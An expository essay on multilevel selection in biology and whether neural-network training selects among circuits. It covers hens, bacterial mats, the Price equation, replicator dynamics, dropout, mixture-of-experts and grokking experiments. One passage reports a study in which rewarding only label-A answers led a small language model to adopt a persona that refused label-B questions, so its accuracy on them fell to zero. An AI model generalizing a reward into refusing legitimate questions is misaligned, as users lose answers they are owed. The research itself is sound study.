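The 2009 model had no separate classes of member, so it did not cover the insect colonies that inspired the word "superorganism". *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) covers them with a model in which each colony has one queen and many sterile workers. All six links hold, whether the colony's phenotype depends on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. However, if it depends on the workers' genes, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen. Workers leave no offspring, so a gene that improves a colony through its workers can spread only if the queen carries copies of it too.

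If workers can lay eggs, or if a colony has several queens, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. This excludes most social insects, since researchers have found complete monopolies by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. Twyman and Gardner also tested introducing new variants as whole groups, as might happen through migration, instead of as scattered individuals. They suggest that all six links might then hold for groups with repressed competition, which would remove the difference between them and clones.

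### Breeding hens by the cage

A breeder can impose selection on groups directly. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Hens that share a cage can injure each other, so egg producers often trim the birds' beaks. Muir housed the daughters of each father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. He housed an unselected control line in single-hen cages.

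| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By generation 6, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as the 9.1% among control hens living alone. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by generation 3. Longer survival also accounts for most of the extra eggs, since days survived doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by about a third.

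Selecting the individual hens that laid the most eggs could have had a different result. If a hen lays well partly by keeping her cage mates away from food, breeding from her may produce more aggressive hens, and a cage full of them may lay less. When whole cages are selected, the harm that hens do to each other counts against their family. But Muir's comparison line was unselected, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better selection on cages works than selection on individuals. The control hens also lived alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by generation 6.

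The results are consistent with the hens treating each other better, because sharing a cage no longer seemed to shorten their lives. They don't prove that this improvement was a group adaptation in Williams's sense. Some families may have survived because their members were hardier, whoever they lived with. The hens in each cage were also sisters or half-sisters, so selection among cages was also selection among families.

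### Bacteria that had to reproduce as groups

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) made groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* reproduce or die out. When this species grows in still broth, it evolves a "wrinkly" type of cell that produces a glue. The glue holds the cells together in a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so mutants that stop making it multiply faster than their neighbours while still benefiting from the mat. These "smooth" cells eventually weaken the mat until it collapses.

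The researchers used the cheats to reproduce the mats. Each generation started with a single wrinkly genotype, which had six days to form a mat. If the mat was intact and contained smooth cells, the smooth cells went into fresh broth for three days, where some of them had to mutate back into wrinkly cells. The most common wrinkly type then founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation.

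In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, a copy of a surviving line from the same population took its place. A control experiment followed the same procedure, except that the researchers discarded the smooth cells and used wrinkly cells to start each stage. Both experiments ran for ten generations. The researchers measured a line's fitness by how many new mats it produced in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by how many cells a mat contained after six days.

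When smooth cells carried the line forward, line fitness rose but cell fitness fell. In the control, both rose, and the cells' improvement was enough to explain the lines' improvement. The control is like the herd of fleet deer, because better cells happened to make better mats.

In the first experiment, the main evidence for an adaptation of the whole comes from a trait that has little to do with growth. Cells evolved to switch more reliably from wrinkly to smooth and back, and lines whose cells switched reliably did better. How well individual cells competed did not predict a line's success. Switching became less common in the control, where it did not help the line.

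In the most successful line, the researchers traced fast switching to a mutation that raised the rate of certain copying errors. A run of seven identical letters in another gene could then easily gain or lose a letter, which turned the wrinkly form off or on. Reversing the mutation made switching slower and less reliable. The mutation arose in one line and spread to all eight in its population.

The researchers concluded in 2014 that the fitness of the lines had become decoupled from that of their cells. Three of them later withdrew this interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022). The cell count covered only the growth of a mat, while line fitness was measured over a full life cycle, so the two figures came from different periods and conditions. Bourrat and colleagues call the comparison "spurious".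 They also support Bourrat's argument about long-run fitness with a proof for populations in which the mix of group sizes becomes stable.

This doesn't cast doubt on the change in switching, which the researchers observed directly. Bourrat and colleagues prefer to explain such results through trade-offs between traits. For example, a cell might use its resources either to divide quickly or to keep its group alive. Living in groups can favour putting more resources into survival, even though this would make the cell less successful alone. They think the clearest sign that a new kind of individual has formed comes later, when a new trait breaks the trade-off that limited its single-celled ancestors.

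### How groups become organisms

In what biologists call a major transition, groups of individuals evolve into a new kind of individual, as when separate genes formed chromosomes or single cells formed animals. Okasha's three-stage account of multicellular life, in which MLS2 gradually replaces MLS1, draws on work by the biologist Richard Michod. The volvocine green algae, which include the single-celled *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* and the multicellular *Volvox carteri*, illustrate this account. Comparing living species helps biologists reconstruct what probably happened, even though these species aren't each other's ancestors.

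At first, cells that stay together gain an advantage, which in these algae was probably protection from predators. The groups then acquire a life cycle of their own, and some cells begin to specialise. In the last stage, which *Volvox* represents, the division of labour is complete and the group reproduces as a unit. Okasha claims that the success of cells and the success of groups have become independent by this stage. Bourrat and colleagues' proof counts against that claim, but not against this order of biological changes.

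The account leaves unclear how the process starts. Selection among groups could explain the complicated features that make a group reproduce reliably, but it can't act on whole groups until they reproduce. *Design for an Individual* compares this to a chicken-and-egg problem. Rainey and Kerr (2010), in *Cheats as first propagules*, also identify collective reproduction as the critical step and propose a life cycle as the solution. The bacterial experiment tested their suggestion that cheats could act as the first reproductive cells.

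Another possible answer is ecological scaffolding, in which something outside the groups makes them reproduce before they can do it themselves. For example, microbes might live in mats around reed stems in a pond. Each stem keeps its mat apart from the others, and when a mat dies, microbes from another mat colonise the empty stem. The mats therefore multiply and die out as groups, although the microbes have not evolved any traits for this. Selection can then favour microbes that work well together, and later those that hold the group together without the reeds. If the reeds then disappear, the groups may continue to reproduce.

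*Design for an Individual* objects that this explanation assumes suitable surroundings happened to exist, and that the microbes might evolve to escape the structure instead of supporting it, for example by dispersing more widely. Groups may also arise without a scaffold if organisms inherit traits that affect whom they interact with, such as how many cells start a new group, and selection favours the traits that increase cooperation.

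Muir and the bacteriologists also provided scaffolds. Muir decided which families would breed, and the bacteriologists moved cells to fresh broth, replaced failed lines and started each mat from a single genotype. The bacteria evolved to get through the life cycle better, but the researchers still ran it. Neither experiment tested whether the groups would keep reproducing after the researchers stopped intervening.

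### Three tests

These cases suggest that selection is more likely to build adaptations of a whole when wholes reproduce, when they differ in ways their offspring inherit, and when something suppresses conflict among their parts.

Conflict matters when a part can gain at the expense of the whole and pass the gain on. Clones have no genetic differences to pass on, policing removes the gain, and sterile workers have no offspring to inherit it. Gardner and Grafen's strict version of the test requires that there be no selection within groups, but groups can evolve useful features before they reach that point, as the bacterial mats did while smooth cells still multiplied at their expense. Starting each mat from one genotype limited the conflict, and the life cycle made the line depend on the smooth cells it produced.

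To test for heritable differences, a biologist can compare groups with their offspring groups. If a group does well because of a lucky combination of members, and its offspring groups have a different combination, selection between groups will have little effect. The genetic switch in the bacteria helped by making one turn of the life cycle more like the next. But a herd of fast deer can also produce fast herds, so it helps to change the groups as well, by moving members between them or altering how members interact.

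Reproduction by wholes distinguishes MLS2 from MLS1. Gardner and Grafen count the offspring of a group's members, and their model of group adaptation doesn't require the group to found another. It also matters whether the whole does the reproducing. A *Volvox* colony produces new colonies itself, whereas Muir's cages had successors only because a breeder filled new cages with the offspring of the chosen families.

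A group can pass all three tests and still have no adaptations of its own. If a clonal group of solitary aphids founded new groups that inherited its success, the groups would reproduce, differ heritably and have little internal conflict, yet each aphid might do just as well alone. Biologists still have to find out whether a particular feature spread because of what it did for the group.

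## Do gradient updates select among circuits?

Gradient steps shift influence between a network's circuits. This resembles selection, and some of the mathematics is the same. But circuits don't have offspring in any obvious sense, so the two processes may still be different.

### Credit from a shared loss

Gradient descent does not score circuits individually. It updates every weight using the gradient of a single loss, which depends on the outputs of the whole network.

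Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and when the input is 1 the right answer is also 1. The output is therefore ab, and a common way to measure the loss is

L = (1 − ab)² / 2

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for a and −0.25 for b, so increasing either weight would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step raises a by 0.05 and b by 0.025.

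Multiplying each change by the size of its slope estimates how much that weight contributed to the fall in loss. The estimates are 0.025 for a and about 0.006 for b, or 0.0313 in total. The loss actually falls by only 0.0298, mostly because the slopes flatten as the output approaches the right answer. Changing one weight at a time and adding the two falls gives 0.0299, which is still slightly too high because the effect of each weight depends on the other.

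Credit is therefore additive only to first order, that is, for steps so small that the slopes hardly change. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimates add up to 0.156, which is more than the entire loss, while the loss actually falls by 0.113.

The weights a and b have the same influence, since setting either one to zero takes the output from 0.5 to 0. Gradient descent still gives a four times as much credit as b, because b is the larger number and so a small change in a has a larger effect on the output than the same change in b. The credit one part gets therefore depends on the rest of the network.

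Also, when circuits depend on each other, the sum of their influences is less meaningful than the population size a biologist gets by adding up cooperators and defectors. The two weights each have an influence of 0.5, which adds up to 1.0, even though the whole output is only 0.5.

### One formula for selection and learning

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one form:

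change = metric × force + bias + noise

The derivation starts with a population whose individuals differ in their traits. The Price equation's selection term, the covariance between trait and fitness, equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the trait's variance. For the tall and short organisms described earlier, the slope was 2 and the variance was 0.25, so the total selection term was 0.5. Frank calls the slope the force and the variance the metric. When there are several traits, the force is a list of slopes and the metric is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together.

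The transmission term of the Price equation becomes the bias, and Frank adds a noise term that averages zero.

| | Natural selection | Training a network |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How fitness changes with each trait | How performance changes with each weight |
| Metric | Covariance matrix of the population's traits | A matrix that the algorithm sets |
| Bias | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Momentum from earlier steps, or a pull on the weights towards zero |
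| Noise | Chance | Random choice of training examples |

A network in training has one set of weights and so no variance. Frank handles this by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike. As the differences shrink, the slope of fitness across the population turns into the ordinary gradient at a single point. The variances shrink towards zero too, so the matrix used as the metric has to come from somewhere else. Frank argues that this is legitimate because the formula works the same way whether the matrix describes real variation in a population or an engineer chooses it.

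In plain gradient descent, the chosen metric is the same learning rate for every weight. Newton's method uses a matrix that makes steps longer where the slope changes slowly and shorter where it changes fast. Adam, an algorithm common in machine learning, builds its metric from earlier steps.

A biological population can't evolve in a direction in which it has no variation. Suppose a population had the average values a = 0.5 and b = 1 from the example above, with a variance of 0.1 in a and none in b. Selection could raise a by 0.05 but could not change b, however much a larger b would help. Gradient descent changes both. It behaves like selection in an imaginary population where every weight varies by the same amount, independently of the others.

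### Traits and individuals

Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis", and derives it mainly by rearranging definitions. The match between the two columns therefore can't show that circuits copy themselves, or that a network contains a population of them.

Each individual in Frank's population is a complete list of parameters, and each parameter is a trait. For a neural network, the individual would be the whole network. A circuit would correspond to a group of traits, like the length and strength of a deer's legs, so the match doesn't treat circuits as individuals. Frank does find something like a population in some training methods, but it isn't made of circuits either. When an algorithm averages the gradients from a batch of training examples, the population is a sample of gradients. In Adam, it is the sequence of weights the network has had over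 time.

A similar problem arises with a result by Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They studied a training method that never calculates a gradient. It makes a small random change to every weight in a network and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss does rise, the method may still keep the change, but it is less likely to do so when the rise is larger. As the random changes get smaller, the method becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, and the noise disappears when averaged over many independent runs.

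If the method never accepts a rise in the loss, the network still moves down the gradient on average, but the length of its steps no longer depends on how steep the slope is (clipped gradient descent).

This method is much closer to selection than a formula alone, because it produces variants and rejects some of them. But the variants are whole networks, so if a random change improves one circuit and damages another, the method must keep or reject both effects together. Whitelam and colleagues also needed only one network at a time, not a population, and they note that more elaborate evolutionary methods don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

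The noise differs too. Whitelam and colleagues change each weight independently, whereas in ordinary training the noise comes from the choice of examples, and one unusual example can push many weights in a coordinated way.

### Two circuits with a fixed total

Circuits look more like a population if they have shares of control that add up to one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this kind. The model contains several fixed policies and uses one at random each time it acts. A policy's share is the probability of using it. Training changes only the policies' scores, which a softmax formula turns into shares that are positive and add up to one.

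Treating the policies as circuits is an extrapolation, but it provides the strongest case for selection among circuits. Suppose one circuit has a share of 0.9 and earns a reward of 1, while another has a share of 0.1 and earns 2. The average reward is 1.1.

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation, in which the growth of a type's share equals that share multiplied by the difference between the type's fitness and the average fitness. With reward as fitness, the rarer circuit's share grows at 0.1 × (2 − 1.1), or 0.09 per unit of time. Barzdukas and colleagues show that training with the natural gradient follows this equation exactly. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the scores change.

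The plain gradient gives a different result. It raises the rarer circuit's score at a rate of 0.09 and lowers the other's at the same rate. Converting scores into shares slows the change again, so the rarer circuit's share grows at a rate of only 0.0162. Because the circuit is rare, changing its score has little effect on the average reward, so the plain gradient changes that score slowly.

The same equations show what happens when the better circuit starts out even rarer.

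| Starting share of the better circuit | Time to reach half, natural gradient | Time to reach half, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |

Making the better circuit ten times rarer adds 2.3 units of time to the wait under the natural gradient, but makes the wait eight or nine times longer under the plain gradient. This difference doesn't depend on the choice of time units, which is arbitrary. True replicators follow the natural-gradient pattern. For example, the drug-resistant RNA in Spiegelman's experiments doubled every two minutes whether it was common or rare.

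Both kinds of gradient eventually give all the control to the best circuits, but they differ when circuits tie for best. Suppose two circuits with shares of 0.6 and 0.3 both earn 2, and a third with a share of 0.1 earns 1. Under the replicator equation, the first two stay in a ratio of two to one as the third disappears. Under the plain gradient, being more common is itself an advantage, so the ratio between the first two grows, at first by about 3% per unit of time.

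Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that roughly fits this picture. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers to the A questions, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions but fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, even though the questions were identical apart from their labels.

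The reward mostly changed which policy the model used. But the researchers had put both policies in the model beforehand. They distinguished the policies by the name in the answer and did not trace either one to a particular group of weights.

Ordinary networks also don't have a separate control for each circuit's share. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) obtains a positive result for natural gradients when every probability can vary freely, but cautions that this doesn't extend to arbitrary networks or to networks with shared features. It gives an example in which a single parameter controls the probabilities and even an exact natural gradient step lowers the average reward under an update rule that adjusts for response length.

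Engineers can design updates that are closer to replicator dynamics. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the natural gradient for the step from scores to probabilities and the ordinary gradient for the network that produces the scores. If each action has its own score and no network links them, the method reproduces a standard version of the replicator equation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds equations of the same type in a simplified model of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It also shows that an update with a penalty on large changes in probability matches these equations to first order. So some training methods come close to the replicator equation, but the equation applies to the probabilities they adjust. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, those are the probabilities of actions, and many circuits may contribute to a single action.

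### One network is one collective

Even if circuits with shares count as a population, multilevel selection also requires selection between groups. The between-group term of the MLS1 equation is a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together across groups. With only one group, neither quantity varies, so the term is zero.

Strictly speaking, an ordinary training run isn't multilevel selection of either kind. Frank doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions. Gardner defines multilevel selection as change driven by covariance with fitness at both the individual and group levels, and a run can have at most one of these covariances because it adjusts a single network. In the example of two circuits under the natural gradient, the covariance between reward and being the better circuit is 0.09. This accounts for the whole change, so all of the selection is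 within the network.

Frank does extend the law to populations divided into groups, adding a between-group metric based on how much the groups' averages vary. For algorithms with a single set of weights, Frank treats a slow outer loop of training as selection between groups and a fast inner loop as selection within them, but ordinary training has no such outer loop.

One could avoid the conclusion by dividing the network into smaller collectives, such as its layers, since the between-layer term would then usually not be zero. But *Design for an Individual* points out, drawing on Bourrat, that a biologist can draw boundaries anywhere and still calculate such a covariance. The result depends on the boundaries and doesn't show which units matter causally. Treating layers as collectives would require evidence from outside the equation that each layer succeeds or fails as a unit.

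Without selection between groups, cooperation in a biological population would usually decline, because defectors would outbreed cooperators within the only group and nothing would counteract them. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the credit for every weight comes from the loss of the whole network. A change that strengthens one circuit but increases the loss gets no credit. The closest biological comparison is Gardner and Grafen's groups with no internal competition, in which a gene can spread only through the success of its group. The bias and noise terms are exceptions. For example, some training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, whether or not that reduces the loss.

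A network's parts can therefore come to work together without any selection between networks. *Design for an Individual* hypothesises that, in evolution, the principles by which neural networks learn could also organise the relationships between organisms before selection can act on the group they form. If so, good organisation inside a network is no evidence of selection between whole networks.

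### Dropout and temporary groups

Some training methods do create many collectives inside one network. In dropout, the training program switches off a random set of the network's units at each step, often half of them. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) describes each step as drawing a random subnetwork, using only its active parts to make predictions and calculate the gradient, and then updating the shared weights. After many steps, the full network behaves roughly like the average of all these subnetworks.

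This resembles a model of group selection by David Sloan Wilson. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* explains that individuals in Wilson's model interact in small local "trait groups". After one generation the groups break up, and the individuals mix and form new ones. Wilson's groups are a standard case of MLS1, because altruism can spread without the groups founding new ones. Dropout's subnetworks are equally short-lived, and what happens in each one affects units that will soon belong to other subnetworks.

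Dropout lacks the step that makes Wilson's model a model of selection. In Wilson's model, more productive groups contribute more individuals to the mix, but dropout doesn't favour productive subnetworks. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced the method, says that dropout at a rate of one half assumes all the subnetworks will eventually count equally.

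The size of the updates may even work against good subnetworks. In the example with two weights, the slopes are proportional to the error, 1 − ab. A subnetwork that already gives the right answer has no error, so it doesn't change the shared weights, while one with a large error may change them a lot. The worst subnetworks therefore often have the most effect on the next step, unlike in Wilson's model, where the best groups most affect the next generation.

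According to *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, random grouping also limits Wilson's model to explaining the spread of weak altruism, in which the altruist gets back enough of the benefit to make up for what it gives up. Strong altruism, which leaves the altruist worse off in absolute terms, can spread only if altruists are grouped together more often than they would be by chance.

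In the earlier example of cooperators and defectors, each cooperator gave up one offspring, and every member of a group gained four times the group's share of cooperators. Whether cooperation could spread through randomly formed groups depends on their size. In a group of four, each cooperator raises the share by a quarter and so gets back exactly the one offspring it gives up. In a pair it would get back two, so cooperation could spread through random pairs. In a group of eight it would get back only half an offspring, so cooperation would need non-random grouping to spread.

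Dropout chooses its subnetworks at random, so at best it would correspond to weak altruism. But altruism is hard to define for a unit in a network. If a unit helps another unit reduce the loss, its own gradient reflects that contribution too, so helping has no obvious disadvantage for it.

The 2012 paper instead compares dropout to sexual reproduction, which may fit better. On one theory of sex, shuffling genes in each generation breaks up large sets that work only in combination, which favours genes that do well in many combinations. Dropout similarly prevents units from relying on particular other units, because any of those may be missing at the next step. The subnetworks are like organisms in a sexual population, and the units are like genes that have to work in many bodies. This comparison explains why dropout helps networks deal with new data, but units still have no way to multiply.

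### Experts that compete for inputs

Competition is clearer in a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many blocks of weights called experts. For each piece of input, such as a word or part of a word, a small component called a router scores every expert, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

Inputs are therefore a limited resource. If the router sends a word to two experts, the others don't process it and learn nothing from it directly. Training also adjusts the router, which tends to send more inputs of a given type to the experts that handle that type well. Those experts then train on more of these inputs and may improve further. As with the plain gradient and the two circuits, an early advantage can grow by itself. Developers often add a penalty or another correction to stop a few experts from receiving most of the inputs, a little like the policing of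 worker bees.

Mixture-of-experts networks come closer to MLS1 than dropout does in two ways. First, the share of inputs an expert receives is a natural measure of its success, and it affects later training. Second, the experts that handle an input together form a temporary group, which the router doesn't select at random. If certain experts do well on the same kinds of input, they will tend to be grouped together again, and strong altruism requires this sort of non-random grouping.

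But an expert that receives more inputs doesn't produce more experts. The number of experts is normally fixed when training starts, and training usually doesn't replace an expert that the router ignores with a copy of a better one. The router also chooses experts separately for each input, so when a pair works well, its members become more likely to be chosen together again, but no new pair is created. An expert's share of the inputs measures how much it is used, which is only analogous to how many offspring it has.

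### Is training still like MLS1?

The best argument for calling training MLS1-like is that MLS1 requires only that particles differ, that some do better than others, and that belonging to a collective affects how well they do. Collectives don't have to reproduce, survive or compete as units. Circuits differ, and gradient descent strengthens those whose extra influence would reduce the loss. How much credit a circuit gets depends on the rest of the network, just as the credit for a depended on b. Experiments on trained networks also suggest that circuits sometimes compete.

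Heredity is harder to find, but if we count a circuit after one gradient step as the offspring of the circuit before it, the parent-offspring correlation that Lewontin required is almost perfect. A circuit changes so little in one step that it resembles its earlier self far more than most organisms resemble their parents.

However, that argument would also imply that a person's muscles evolve by natural selection. Muscles differ, some grow faster than others, and each closely resembles itself the day before. Exercise strengthens the muscles a person uses, while unused muscles shrink, and the benefit of strengthening one depends on the others. Nobody concludes that muscles evolve by natural selection, because they grow without reproducing. Lewontin similarly excluded the earliest complex molecules because they formed without templates.

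Two circuits in a network may resemble each other because the same training examples favoured the same computation in both. This resemblance isn't heredity, because neither circuit got its structure from the other. Ordinary gradient descent has no step that copies a successful circuit into another part of the network.

Ordinary training also involves little of the conflict between levels that MLS1 helps biologists explain. The gradient doesn't reward a circuit for gaining influence at the network's expense, and there are no other networks for a cooperative circuit to benefit from. The case against applying MLS1 to ordinary training is therefore stronger than the case for it. "Selection" reasonably describes how training shifts control between policies that are already present, as it did between Alice and Bob, but MLS1 also requires circuits that multiply within more than one collective. A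 training method could meet these requirements by running several networks together and copying the most useful circuits from one to another.

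## What do experiments show about competition between circuits?

Researchers have seen one way of solving a task replace another inside a single network, mostly in networks far smaller than commercial ones. These replacements resemble selection among circuits, but calling them selection requires a way to tell where one circuit ends and another begins.

### Are circuits definite enough to be units of selection?

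The smallest candidate is the neuron, which combines the signals it receives into a single number called its activation. For years, many interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, thought neurons weren't useful units because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, a gradient step that strengthened one neuron could strengthen several unrelated circuits at once.

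In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped collect. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

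Some of the apparent mixing develops in steps during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". By the end of training its triggers look unrelated, but each developed from the one before. Such a neuron has a continuous history, as a unit of selection should, but its function changes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model has the same effect in prompts that have little in common. It pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about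 the writer of the fourth Gospel.

Even if most neurons are readable, the circuits they form may not be separate. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that each prediction depends on a small part of the network. But when inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models, that small part still contained many neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

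Researchers can trace which of these neurons contribute to a particular answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this, after finding that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of the features that researchers extract with a separately trained model. But listing the neurons that contribute does not show that they form a unit that can gain or lose as a whole. Tigges and colleagues found that some neurons play different roles in combination with different neurons, so one neuron may belong to several circuits, whereas animals seldom share organs.

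CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started out thinking of circuits as "units of selection" and came to see the question of where a circuit begins and ends as the main problem. The predictions depend on how a circuit and its environment are defined. One possible solution is to look for parts that survive or disappear together, but this risks circularity. If a circuit is defined as whatever rises and falls together, then circuits rise and fall as units by definition.

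Experiments on small networks partly avoid the problem. Researchers can choose a task with two known solutions that give different answers on some inputs. The network's answers on those inputs then show which solution controls its output, even if the two share weights.

### Cheap circuits and expensive ones

Much of the early evidence comes from grokking, a pattern that Power and colleagues reported in 2021. A network first learns to answer all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones, as if it had memorised the answers. If training continues long enough, it starts to get new examples right too.

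Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained this as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Their main task was to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A circuit can therefore keep large weights only if they reduce the loss enough to counteract this shrinkage.

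Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A generalising circuit, which does the addition, handles new examples with the weights it already has. Above a critical training set size, the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches later.

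A simplified version of their model illustrates the switch. Suppose the two circuits together must give the right answer a score of 10. A circuit with κ layers that supplies a score of w incurs a penalty of P²w^(2/κ), where P is larger for less efficient circuits. Let P² be 1 for the generalising circuit and 4 for the memorising one.

| Score from generalising circuit | Score from memorising circuit | Cost with one layer | Cost with two layers |
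|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With one layer, each extra point of score adds a larger penalty than the last, so the total penalty is lowest when the memorising circuit still produces a fifth of the score. With two layers, each point adds the same penalty, so the more efficient circuit ends up producing the whole score. Varma and colleagues proved that their model allows both outcomes.

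To measure efficiency, researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real data that the generalising circuit supplied over 95% of the output. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not.

Varma and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse. They trained networks on every possible sum until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training them on only some of the sums. If enough sums remained, the networks still generalised. Below a sharp threshold, their accuracy on the missing sums fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted, because decay affects both circuits alike.

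Near the threshold, where the circuits are about equally efficient, a network might keep a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues did 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. That is a small number, but random differences between runs make it hard to get circuits that are equally efficient.

The explanation's main weakness is that grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other built-in bias toward efficient circuits. They also warn that larger models contain many circuits that contribute to different parts of a task, so the competition may not be between just two circuits.

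### A small group of neurons takes over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for competing circuits among a network's neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network was given 1,000 examples from which to learn which three numbers mattered. It had a single layer of 1,000 neurons, and training included weight decay.

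At various points in training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. Early on, the network needed a large share of its neurons. After it had learned to generalise, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons had been about as large as those of the rest until shortly before this change, when they grew rapidly and the weights of most other neurons shrank. These few neurons came to reproduce the whole network's answers by themselves, while the remaining neurons did so less and less well.

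This is close to a direct record of influence passing from one group of neurons to another. But the researchers identified the winning group at the end of training and traced it backwards. They didn't remove either group partway through to see whether the other would grow faster, so they inferred the competition from the timing.

The larger group may also do more than memorise. On a separate addition task, Merrill and colleagues found that a network already got some new sums right before it grokked, about as many as it could answer by swapping the order of the numbers in sums it had seen. The winning group was also larger than it needed to be, since four neurons can solve the three-number problem, but none of the five runs found that solution. Training favoured the better of the circuits it had developed, not necessarily the best possible one.

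### Races for the same error

Circuits can also compete without weight decay, because they learn from the same errors. Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two circuits' outputs, and that the gradient for both is proportional to the remaining error. If the faster circuit removes 90% of the error, the slower one then learns at a tenth of its earlier speed, even though the faster circuit hasn't damaged it.

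Merrill and colleagues used a loss that dropped to exactly zero for any example the network answered correctly by a wide enough margin, so those examples stopped producing gradients. Weight decay would then shrink the weights until some margins became too narrow and the affected examples produced gradients again. This may have allowed the small group of neurons to grow, though Merrill and colleagues did not test it.

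If circuits compete to reduce the error, the speed at which each is learned should help predict whether a network memorises first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on modular division with small transformers of many sizes. They measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers, and how long they took to learn the real task well enough to solve new examples. Memorising the random answers required storing as much information as memorising the real training set would.

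Large networks memorised much faster than small ones. How long this took depended almost entirely on how much of the network's storage capacity the answers would fill. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorise answers that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Larger networks also generalised faster, but the speed-up was smaller. Small networks therefore generalised straight away, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything, while larger ones memorised first.

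The network size at which the two times crossed was related to, but did not exactly match, the size at which every run began to show a delay. The fitted formulas also predicted that with divisors above about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run. Song and Ye found no such size among those they tried with divisors 197 and 199.

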